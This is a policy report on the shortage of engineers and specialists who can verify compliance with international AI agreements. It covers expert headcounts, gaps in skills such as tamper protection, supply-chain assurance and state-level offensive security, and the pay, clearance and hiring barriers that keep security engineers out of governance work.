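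In his lecture *Scientists, Engineers, and the Challenges of Technologies That Impact Everyone*, which uses AI as one of its examples, Glaser (2025) contrasts nuclear technology with newer technologies. Governments funded and controlled nuclear technology, and people could often tell civilian equipment from military. Private companies fund the newer technologies, which are used throughout the economy and can have identical civilian and military versions. Glaser draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who call this combination a "dead zone" for arms-control agreements. If they are right, training more experts won't be enough to produce a treaty.

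Universities did give the physicists some independence. In 1985 the US government began offering academics grants to research Reagan's missile defence programme. By May 1986, 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed a pledge to refuse the money, according to Gronlund. Professors could refuse because their salaries didn't depend on the programme. An AI expert employed by a developer or paid by a chip maker would find it harder to say publicly that a mechanism doesn't work.

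Time may be a bigger problem than money. Funders gave flexHEG research more in 2024 than the US government gave Glaser's warhead project over five years. But the AI grants mostly pay for building mechanisms, and apprenticeships need years of support. The Joint Verification Experiment came fourteen years after Princeton's programme was founded. A doctoral programme that opened in 2027 would produce its first graduates in the early 2030s, by which time AI companies may have replaced most of the chips that today's proposals concern. A mid-career fellowship like Stanford's could produce useful people within a year or two.

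Expertise also fades if nobody renews it. Physicists had become less involved with nuclear risks, so in 2020 Carnegie Corporation funded a joint effort by Princeton and the American Physical Society to re-engage them. By 2023 the resulting coalition had nearly 1,000 members.

### Is there a university programme like this for AI?

The closest counterpart in 2026 may be part of the same Princeton programme. The Program on Science and Global Security now lists "Cyber & AI" among its seven areas of work, alongside nuclear weapons, verification and biotechnology. Its website describes the area in one line, about controlling the risks that information technologies pose to international peace. That line doesn't show how many people work on it or whether they study chips.

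Princeton already has much of what an AI programme would need, including doctoral students, a journal, foreign visitors and researchers who have designed a verification method with a cryptographer. It would still have to find people who know how to attack AI hardware. Engineering departments that employ such people could also start their own programme and hire policy specialists.

Researchers at Oxford have published a long report on verifying AI agreements, and academic hardware engineers helped to write the 2024 workshop paper on chip mechanisms, but these publications do not give students several years of supervised work in both fields. Current AI fellowships and bootcamps last from a few days to two years, and their participants then leave. A full counterpart to Princeton's nuclear programme would need permanent staff who could still advise former students ten years later. It is unclear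 whether any university has appointed such staff for AI verification.

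## Which gaps in expertise persist?

A university hiring permanent staff in AI verification would have very few candidates. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver, a grantmaker at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced AI infrastructure security with regard to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Many of them also do other work, so she puts their combined effort at the equivalent of perhaps 40 to 60 full-time jobs.

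Her definition covers five problems: protecting AI models from theft and tampering, controlling who may use them, verifying how data centres use their chips, getting useful work from AI systems that may be untrustworthy, and finding AI systems that run without permission. She counts 20 to 30 contributors to verification, but estimates that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure and a similar number on watermarks and other ways to show where digital content came from.

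Chaver listed the organisations working on each problem and estimated how many people at each contributed to relevant projects. She calls the study "relatively shallow" and says it probably missed independent and non-public research. Chip makers and intelligence agencies publish little, so her count may leave out some of the people with the most relevant experience. She also counts a professor who spends one day a month on the subject the same as a full-time engineer. She lists on-chip mechanisms such as flexHEG under controlling who may use models, where she counts only two to ten people. Including them under verification would raise that figure slightly.

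In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026), Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimates that about 15 engineers in the world work full-time on verification. He thinks they work in fewer than a dozen projects, and that fewer than three of these have more than five full-time staff. Chaver's figures imply that the average contributor spends a third to a half of their time on the work, so her 20 to 30 people would equal 7 to 15 full-time staff, which roughly agrees with Milton's estimate.

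The agreement between Chaver's and Milton's counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a field this small they probably had the same few organisations in mind. Both also want more people to join. Chaver's employer funds people who move into this work, and Milton admits to "talking our own book" because his firm would benefit from government spending. Judging by attendance at the AViD workshop, more specialists are interested than either count includes, though attending for a day is much easier than contributing.

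### What the Berkeley workshop asked for

By mid-April 2026, about 40 people had met in Berkeley, California, for a two-day workshop to plan verification tools for future AI treaties. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, initiated the workshop. Naci Cankaya, who reported on it in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, wrote that the field was "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding".

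The participants mostly agreed that the first thing to build was a system much like the one in Cankaya's later working draft. They thought small demonstrations using off-the-shelf parts could be realistic enough to be useful.

Cankaya's long list of the people needed includes data-centre network engineers, cryptographers, formal verification researchers, hardware security specialists, and experts in analogue circuits and in chips that use light. It also includes engineers who build hardware for high-frequency trading, presumably because they are used to processing network data at great speed. Outside engineering, Cankaya wants entrepreneurs, funders, programme managers, diplomats, veterans of arms control, and people who know China's AI companies and researchers.

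This list suits the design the workshop favoured, which puts the checking equipment outside the AI chips. Someone who preferred on-chip mechanisms would ask for more chip architects and firmware engineers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a lack of shared vision holds the field back as well as a lack of people, and that clear goals make it easier to hire and raise money. A research director can't know which specialists are missing before choosing a claim and a broad design.

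### Which parts of the technology lag

Amodo has graded progress on the technology for rerunning declared work in its *Verification SITREP*. Lucid Computing summarises the grades. The algorithms have advanced significantly, but almost everything needed to turn them into a working system has not. Amodo grades four areas as not on track:

- the security of the computers that rerun the work
- verification reporting, which presumably means how a system tells the parties what it found
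- assurance that operators have installed network taps correctly
- physical security and audits.

Attempts by red teams to break the recomputation system have not started.

The grades describe technology, so they are only indirect evidence about people's expertise. A red team can't attack a system before somebody builds it, and engineers tend to start with algorithms because that work requires only a computer. Amodo and Lucid both work on the neglected areas, so they have an interest in drawing attention to them. Still, the lagging areas are those that require experience with buildings, cables and opponents, which fits the complaints from Berkeley.

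The table lists seven kinds of missing expertise. The last column labels them as gaps in literacy, experience, or facilities and access. Teaching can close gaps in literacy, while organisations have to recruit to fill gaps in experience. Gaps in facilities or access remain even after organisations have hired the right people. These labels are judgements, and most gaps are mixed.

| Kind of knowledge | What is missing | Who probably has it | Main gap |
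|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tamper protection | Enclosures, seals and guarding that work in a building the prover controls | Makers of secure hardware, weapons laboratories, nuclear inspectors | Experience and facilities |
| Installing and auditing devices | Evidence that the taps cover every cable and stay in place | Data-centre operators and network engineers | Experience and access |
| Supply-chain assurance | Evidence that nobody altered a device before delivery | Chip makers and defence contractors | Experience and access |
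| State-level offensive skill | Attackers who know how a capable government would work | Intelligence and military agencies | Experience |
| Formal verification | Precise statements of what to prove, and proofs that cover the running system | Universities and software security firms | Literacy, then recruitment |
| Standards writing | Technical texts that a law or treaty could cite | Standards bodies and large companies | Literacy and experience |
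| China's technical community | Chinese verification specialists, and outsiders who know their work | Very few people | Literacy and access |

Staffing a team of five for each kind would take 35 full-time people, more than twice Milton's estimate of the engineers now working in the field.

### What teaching can fix

Some gaps that look like a lack of engineering experience are a lack of technical literacy among policy researchers. Suppose a treaty requires taps on 10,000 cables inside a data centre, and the operator has left one cable untapped. An inspector who checks 300 cables at random has a 3% chance of finding it. Random checks work poorly here because one fast cable could carry a lot of hidden traffic. A policy researcher who understands sampling could see, without knowing how to install a tap, that the treaty needs a complete inspection or a separate way to detect traffic that bypasses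 the taps.

Verification reporting is probably the area on Amodo's list where governance researchers could help soonest. Somebody has to decide what a report contains, who receives it, how large a mismatch triggers an investigation, and how long the operator has to answer. These questions resemble ones that lawyers and arms-control specialists already handle. Engineers need the answers too, because a system that reports only "pass" or "fail" needs different software from one that reports a margin of error.

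Chaver lists standards development among the skills in shortest supply. She says the field has few technical standards ready for legislators to adopt and few meetings that bring industry together. She cites the SL5 Task Force, which consults both AI companies and national security officials, as an organisation that takes adoption seriously. Researchers can start learning to write standards early, though reading alone is not enough. A standard for network taps, for example, would have to specify the hash function, the accuracy of the timestamps and who may open the cabinet.

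According to Chaver, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy first publicly promoted checking the location of AI chips. The idea later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. Her example shows that a think tank can set engineers a useful task. It is weaker evidence that a think tank can do the same for treaties, because Nvidia's feature does not have to convince a rival government.

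Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or circuit meets a written specification. People in a neighboring field already have this expertise. Chaver estimates that 120 to 150 people work on securing code written by AI systems, a field that includes formal verification, and she describes verification experts as useful without putting them among the most urgent needs. But governance researchers first have to help define terms such as "inference", because if the specification is wrong, hiring more mathematicians would only produce proofs of the wrong statement.

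### What needs recruitment

Experience of attacking well-defended targets for a state is much harder to get. Chaver says organisations that develop these technologies need people with this experience to make sure their solutions are robust, and Milton says they are also needed to red-team verification systems. *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a companion post to Chaver's shortlist, lists intelligence work among the backgrounds that would help with verification, along with experience of data-centre security and of AI workloads at a low level.

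*The AI Security Landscape*, a talk published by FAR.AI, cites interviewees from the intelligence community who said that China's government directly employs more than 100,000 attackers. The figure is second-hand, and it isn't directly comparable to the 20 to 30 people working on verification, since most of those attackers will never look at a verification device. But a state that wanted to defeat such a device could assign a team larger than the whole verification field.

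A course can teach the routes such a team might take, like altering a part in transit or recruiting a technician. Judging which route a particular agency would try first, and how long it would take, depends on having seen similar operations. Researchers with that experience would improve threat models as well as red teams, because they could tell a policy writer that a proposal includes an unrealistic attack or omits a cheaper one.

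Physical security features less in the lists of needed experts than its grade suggests it should. Chaver asks mainly for security engineers, AI infrastructure engineers, standards writers and leaders. Cankaya asks for hardware security specialists and arms-control veterans, some of whom would know about seals and guarding. Neither mentions people who design locks, alarms or secure rooms, although the Berkeley participants discussed how to keep intruders away from sensitive components on both the prover's and the verifier's side. The working draft on checks between rival states makes physical security a prerequisite for its design. An organisation that recruits only from cybersecurity would probably still lack this expertise.

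Supply-chain assurance needs people who know how devices are made and shipped. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* proposes that researchers assess the supply-chain risks of the verification equipment itself and plan how to produce it securely. The Berkeley participants faced a smaller version of this problem when they compared parts for a demonstration tap. Network cards with built-in processors are easier to use in experiments, but field-programmable gate arrays have better security properties. A demonstration built quickly with network cards might therefore teach engineers little about whether the final device could be trusted.

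Several of these gaps can affect the same problem. The companion post describes a scale of protection for model weights, from Security Level 1, for attackers with little skill, to Security Level 5, for expert state attackers. Cankaya reports that the workshop found a possible conflict between Level 5's requirements for encrypted network traffic and the use of taps, and discussed ways around it. Resolving this requires someone who knows how to protect a data centre from spies and someone who knows what an inspector has to read. If they work separately, they may produce a secure data centre that nobody can inspect or an inspection system that helps a spy.

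Chaver's account suggests that recruits are scarcest in technical organisations. She describes a process in which policy research organisations define a problem and suggest solutions, technical organisations develop them, and standards or regulation get them adopted. She considers the policy research organisations the most mature and able to absorb more staff, while technical organisations outside the AI companies are "pretty underdeveloped" and often missing altogether. A governance researcher's good proposal may therefore have nobody to build it.

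### What needs facilities and access

Even skilled engineers need a data centre to practise installing taps, and devices they can break to test enclosures. Milton suggests that the UK government use the data centres in its AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for AI infrastructure, and national computing facilities such as the Isambard supercomputer for this work. Lucid's testbed in a European research institute is an early attempt to provide such a site.

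Milton's precedent is a series of mock weapons inspections that Britain ran on its own sensitive sites around 1988 to 1990. They tested whether a site could prove its compliance without revealing secrets. An AI version could have one team run a declared workload while another inspects it, and record any confidential information the inspectors could have learned. This would train the hosts as well as the inspectors. It would be a weaker test of whether inspectors can detect cheating, because a government inspecting its own site has little reason to hide a training run convincingly.

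Milton recommends joint experiments between governments and AI companies. He proposes that the AI Security Institute start by reviewing existing pilots and perhaps trying to disguise training as inference, which would not require it to fund any outside group. The institute already has AI specialists and close ties to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, so it could give a pilot the offensive security experience that a small firm would otherwise have to hire. He also argues that staff who had done this work could advise British negotiators. An outside review could embarrass Milton's firm, which runs one of the pilots, as easily as help it.

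Money is a smaller obstacle than access to working data centres, at least by government standards. Milton estimates that total spending so far on technical research into verification for international coordination is less than £15 million, and possibly as little as £5 million. A government could match that from a modest research budget, but only an operator can let inspectors into a working data centre.

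Access to China is the gap that money and teaching can do least to close. Cankaya reports that the participants found a small but growing AI safety community in mainland China, but that a community working on treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent". Leading Chinese companies mostly did not express serious concern about AI risks in public. The participants were unsure how much this reflected the companies' views and how much caution about speaking openly.

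Hiring people who read Chinese and follow China's chip industry would improve Western organisations' proposals, but it would not create Chinese engineers who can examine a tap and tell their own government whether it is safe to install. The participants also discussed when and how to include Chinese researchers. Waiting until a design is finished would make the work simpler, but Chinese specialists would then have to approve or reject a foreign device without having helped choose the claims it checks.

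## Why do so few security engineers join governance organisations?

Governance organisations and their funders have struggled for years to hire security people. In February 2018, Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, began looking for a full-time information security expert. The expert would work out which security measures were feasible for the funder's grantees, help introduce them, and help build a field of security people concerned with global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI and biological weapons. More than a year later, Zabel and Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* that the search had failed.

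Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, described a "seller's market" in which talented candidates could often choose between jobs running large teams for six- or seven-figure pay. Open Philanthropy's job offered less prestige and didn't match a recognised job title, which put off cautious candidates. Hiring was also hard for the funder because it knew too little about the field to judge candidates easily, it worried about giving someone new access to sensitive information, and its grantees might have felt pressure to work with anyone it hired.

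This account comes from one employer, and the job was to protect organisations rather than assess verification proposals, but it includes most of the explanations considered below. Much of the other evidence comes from job adverts, which show what employers offer but not why engineers choose other work. Nobody seems to have surveyed security engineers who considered governance work and decided against it.

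### Pay

80,000 Hours says AI companies pay technical staff much more than governments and think tanks do, and that the gap widens with seniority. Current adverts support this. Anthropic offers $405,000 a year for its *Platform Hardware Security* role, which involves building firmware and attestation systems for its own machines. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offers at most $200,000 for its *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher* role, which had a September 2026 deadline.

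The table adds two jobs at RAND, a research organisation, and one at Palo Alto Networks, a security company. The RAND jobs are *AI Security Resident* (2026) and *AI Policy Resident* (2026). The federal figures come from the *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for staff around Dallas. The two British jobs are at the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. One is for a cyber security researcher and the other is for a *Research Engineer*.

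| Job | Advertised pay per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Think-tank researcher | $71,000–100,000 | IAPS |
| Senior think-tank researcher | $101,000–200,000 | IAPS |
| AI policy resident | $110,900–183,300 | RAND |
| AI security resident | $118,500–261,400 | RAND |
| US federal employee, grades 13 to 15 | $115,711–197,200 | NRC |
| British government cyber security researcher | £85,000 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
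| British government AI research engineer | £145,000 | *Research Engineer* |
| Security company employee | $188,000–304,075 | Palo Alto Networks |
| AI company hardware security engineer | $405,000 | Anthropic |

An engineer who left the Anthropic job for the top of the IAPS range would lose about half their salary. Moving to an ordinary federal job would mean a slightly larger pay cut, because the law caps pay in those jobs at $197,200. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* includes a 33.94% increase to basic pay in Washington, but the cap still applies.

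Pay is a weaker explanation for engineers at security companies. RAND's pay range for security residents overlaps with most of the Palo Alto Networks range, so some engineers could move without a pay cut, although Palo Alto Networks may add shares and a bonus. RAND also pays its best-paid security residents 43% more than its best-paid policy residents, which suggests it already adjusts for the market. IAPS can hire in most countries, and $100,000 is a much better offer in some of them than in San Francisco.

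The Anthropic figure is also for an unusually demanding job that most security engineers couldn't get. The company prefers candidates with at least eight years in systems security.

### Short contracts and slow hiring

Governance jobs are often fixed-term. IAPS offers a one-year contract that may become permanent. A year earlier, its advert *Researchers / Senior Researchers* was for permanent posts at similar pay. RAND appoints security residents for two or three years. The Alan Turing Institute, the British national institute for AI, advertised a two-year post in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465.

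Job insecurity probably deters security engineers less than it deters policy researchers. Security engineers are in demand, so one whose contract ends can find another job fairly easily. Zabel and Muehlhauser used this argument to encourage people to train in security, since those who never found a job reducing catastrophic risks could still have a well-paid career. But a short contract is riskier for someone whose right to live in a country depends on their job.

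Slow hiring is a much stronger explanation for government than for think tanks. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for Law & AI, examines how quickly the US government could bring in outside AI security experts during a crisis, such as the theft of a powerful model. Even the three hiring routes the institute considers most suitable, which skip the usual competition between applicants, typically take three to six months. Ordinary recruitment for permanent jobs often takes longer.

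IAPS, by contrast, closed applications on 20 September and aimed to decide by early October. An engineer with several offers could accept a think-tank job before a federal agency finished its hiring paperwork.

### Clearances and citizenship

Some government work also requires a security clearance. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a Secret clearance takes several months on average, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence usually takes at least six months and often a year or more. Only US citizens can get a clearance, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts in the United States. Past drug use can disqualify applicants at some agencies but not at others. Even people who already have a clearance may wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept it.

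Britain has similar obstacles. UK AISI says that the standard Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and that Developed Vetting, the more thorough check, usually requires at least ten. The Turing post, a two-year job paying about £50,000, requires eligibility for Developed Vetting, so an engineer who moved to Britain in 2018 would usually be ineligible.

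Clearance requirements don't explain why think tanks have few security engineers. RAND prefers security residents who can get a clearance but doesn't require it, and it will consider supporting visas. It does require a clearance for some other posts, including a job in Washington that pays $137,000 to $246,600. IAPS says applicants don't need a background in national security.

A verification researcher can do a lot of useful work from public sources. But comparing a proposal with what intelligence agencies know about hidden data centres would probably require a clearance, so clearance rules matter more as the work gets closer to a treaty. The rules can also make government work more attractive to citizens who qualify, because a clearance opens up other jobs later.

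### More writing than building

80,000 Hours warns that people in technical governance may spend more time writing and talking about technical subjects than building things, which frustrates some and suits others. According to the adverts, Anthropic's engineer will design secure start-up systems, test firmware for weaknesses and try out defences before the company uses them, while the IAPS researcher will write research papers and respond quickly to requests from officials.

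RAND is somewhere in between. Its security residents might develop threat models or build software to test the hacking abilities of AI systems, and they also write policy briefs. Applicants can send either a writing sample or a code sample, so an engineer who has never published anything can still apply.

Private firms are more likely than governance organisations to offer engineers work building verification technology. Effective Altruism's jobs site, the *Opportunities Board*, lists a hardware engineering post at Lucid Computing, which is building the verification testbed in Europe. The engineer would write low-level software for attestation and trusted execution, and work with chip makers on security. An engineer who wants to help verify AI agreements can do so without joining a think tank.

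Many security people enjoy writing, though. Palo Alto Networks lists published articles, books and research papers among its preferred qualifications. The profession also has a long tradition of publishing attacks, but a think tank usually can't offer anything to attack.

### Employers who can't judge candidates

A small think tank may have only one security engineer. One reader of Zabel and Muehlhauser's post, who had run security at a start-up, wrote that people early in a security career need good technical mentors, experience of real attacks, red-team work, and practice in getting non-technical colleagues to adopt security measures. A think tank can easily provide only the last of these. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested training in a top industry team, such as Google's, or perhaps at an intelligence agency. This is sensible advice, but it sends newcomers to employers that can afford to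 keep them.

The lack of senior security staff also makes hiring harder. Open Philanthropy struggled to judge candidates because nobody there knew the field. The Institute for Law & AI describes the same problem in federal agencies, where hiring managers may not know enough about AI to evaluate specialists. It adds that the usual filters could reject some capable independent researchers because they have only a bachelor's degree.

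Some organisations may not be looking for specialists. IAPS wants "strong frontier-AI-governance generalists" for its security team, and values fluency in AI governance and safety above experience in a particular domain. Offensive and defensive cyber operations are one of seven kinds of expertise it lists as useful. It also asked people to send the advert directly to strong candidates instead of posting it publicly, so engineers with no contacts in the field probably did not see it.

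In 2025, the experience IAPS looked for in recruits varied by team. For its work on computing power, it preferred technical candidates with experience of semiconductors, AI chip design or secure data centres. RAND goes further and would like security residents who have completed US military training in offensive cyber operations. These adverts are aimed at the right people, but they don't show whether any applied.

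### Getting back into security

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected security experts to gain less professional standing from working for Open Philanthropy or its grantees than from working at a large technology company. An engineer who spends two years writing policy briefs may also fall behind on current attacks and tools. The *Opportunities Board* lists skill-building among the benefits of the Lucid Computing job but not of the RAND security residency, though these labels are only rough.

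Government service can complicate the return further. The Institute for Law & AI explains that US officials may have a conflict of interest if they own shares in a company affected by their work, and many AI company employees are partly paid in shares. Few would want to sell them for a job lasting a few months. Other rules restrict what officials can do after they leave, which could interfere with an engineer's next job.

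This barrier may be getting weaker, because AI companies, security firms and government institutes now all hire people with "AI security" in their job titles. Several of these employers would probably be interested in someone who had spent two years working out how a state might attack an AI data centre, though it is less clear whether they would value two years of writing about treaties.

### Doubts about the risks or the proposals

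Some security engineers may think that catastrophic risks from AI are exaggerated, or that the proposed mechanisms wouldn't work. Zabel and Muehlhauser struggled to hire people who weren't already motivated by these risks, but this doesn't show that candidates rejected the arguments. Someone who had never thought about the risks, or who agreed with the arguments but had a better offer, would also have turned the job down.

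Governance organisations may themselves be selecting for people who believe AI could cause a catastrophe. IAPS's list of the most important qualities in a candidate begins with the ability to reason about "catastrophic risks from advanced AI". An engineer who is good at finding faults in hardware but doubts those risks might not apply, even though attacking a power meter for a think tank doesn't require believing in them. RAND, by contrast, describes the work as securing AI systems and assessing their cyber capabilities, which a sceptic could happily do.

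Doubts about the proposals deserve more attention, because engineers such as Ansari have already raised some in print. An engineer whose first contact with the field is a brief calling a chip tamper-proof may reasonably decide to work elsewhere. A proposal that names its adversary and lists what it can't detect would be more likely to attract engineers.

### What has changed since 2019

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that organisations working on catastrophic risks wanted between 3 and 15 security experts in 2019. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and that it could at least plausibly exceed 75. Chaver recently estimated that the equivalent of 40 to 60 people work full-time on AI infrastructure security, which is already more than 25. The comparison is rough because Chaver was estimating how many people work in the field, while Zabel and Muehlhauser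 were predicting demand.

Competition for security engineers has changed more than the number of jobs. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected people who care about catastrophic risks to be more willing to accept the drawbacks of unconventional jobs. But these people can now work on AI risk at an AI company for much higher pay. Zabel and Muehlhauser also argued that a security team at a leading AI project could do a lot of good by preventing the theft of dangerous technology. Governance organisations therefore can't rely on a sense of purpose to make up for lower pay.

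Demand for security engineers is also rising elsewhere. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026. If a leading AI company has to staff this work with its own product engineers, a think tank will probably find specialists hard to recruit. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. 80,000 Hours expects outside auditing to grow as more AI regulations take effect.

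Auditors will recruit many of the engineers that governance organisations want, but some of those recruits will be doing governance work. An engineer who inspects a company's security for an auditor learns what companies can hide from inspectors, which would be useful for designing verification later.

### Borrowing people

Secondments let employees work elsewhere while keeping their original job to return to. US agencies already use them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A university, non-profit or federally funded research centre can lend someone to an agency for up to two years, and the loan can be extended by up to two more. The lender can keep paying the person's salary, and a foundation can cover the cost.

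The arrangement works, but it takes an average of three to six months from the first paperwork to the start date, and sometimes a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The law also excludes for-profit companies, which employ many of the relevant experts. Congress could include them, as the institute suggests, with safeguards against undue influence, since an AI company's engineer would otherwise be helping to write rules for their own employer.

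NIST's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) describes a related arrangement, in which the US standards agency works with a senior AI and cybersecurity researcher through an academic institution. A think tank could make a simpler agreement with a university hardware laboratory, since neither side would need security clearance. A doctoral student or lecturer could spend a term reviewing proposals and then return to the laboratory.

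Part-time advising has a mixed record. One reader of Zabel and Muehlhauser's post replied that hiring security consultants had been no harder than other hiring, at perhaps $200 an hour or more. But Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, and they hadn't met its needs. It wanted someone to develop threat models for attacks by states, design partly customised systems, find out how staff coped with them and train people to use them, which a visiting consultant can't easily do.

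Reviewing a verification proposal is a much smaller task. A consultant could read a draft, question its authors and write up the faults in about 40 hours, which would cost $8,000 at $200 an hour. The interviews by Baker and colleagues, and the August 2024 workshop on chip mechanisms, suggest that specialists can improve proposals without changing jobs. But a consultant might need the first few hours to learn how a treaty's threat model differs from a commercial one.

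Agencies can also appoint experts and consultants, including people from private companies, who work only when needed. They can't do the work of the agency's regular staff, and the agency can't pay them more than the equivalent of about $163,000 a year in 2025. The institute's most ambitious proposal, which nobody has tried for AI yet, is a national AI reserve corps, a pool of experts who would already have clearances, train together and be able to start quickly in a crisis.

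### Paying for the move, the firm or the engineer

Funded transitions pay people while they change fields, and the main example is the fellowships that place technologists in government. Horizon's placement record is good, but it doesn't separate out security engineers. Zabel and Muehlhauser's post had a small effect in the other direction, as one reader said it led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google. A funder that wants more engineers in governance could offer a year's salary and help finding a job afterwards, then publish how many stayed.

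Governance organisations can also contract an engineering firm. The engineers then keep their colleagues, equipment and careers, and can build things. The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing are early examples, with no published results yet. Contracting is probably the most promising remedy for work that involves hardware, because it deals with several of the barriers at once.

Governments may find it harder to contract outside engineers. The Institute for Law & AI reports that choosing a supplier under US procurement rules can take up to two years, so agencies would have to sign flexible contracts before they need them. Contractors are exempt from most conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees, which makes it easier to bring in AI company staff. But contractors can't make decisions on the government's behalf, and an agency must have staff who can evaluate their work and come up with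 alternatives. Think tanks need such staff too, though the law doesn't require it. Otherwise, a firm that sells power meters may end up deciding whether power meters are good enough.

The British government has tried higher pay. The research engineer's £145,000 at the AI Security Institute is a base salary of £68,770 plus a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230, so more than half of it is outside the normal scale. The success of the institute's red team suggests this approach can attract skilled people, though access to unreleased models probably helps too. In the United States, Horizon's Rapid Response Fellowship also pays senior fellows well above the federal cap, but it has no results yet.

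Matching Anthropic's $405,000 would cost a small think tank as much as four researchers at the top of IAPS's junior salary range. A consultant at $200 an hour would cost almost the same over a 2,000-hour year, so consultants save money only when the need is occasional. A think tank that publishes two or three verification proposals a year would do better to pay for a week's review of each. One that plans to write a dozen, or to build a prototype, probably needs its own engineer, and should expect to pay them more than it pays its director.
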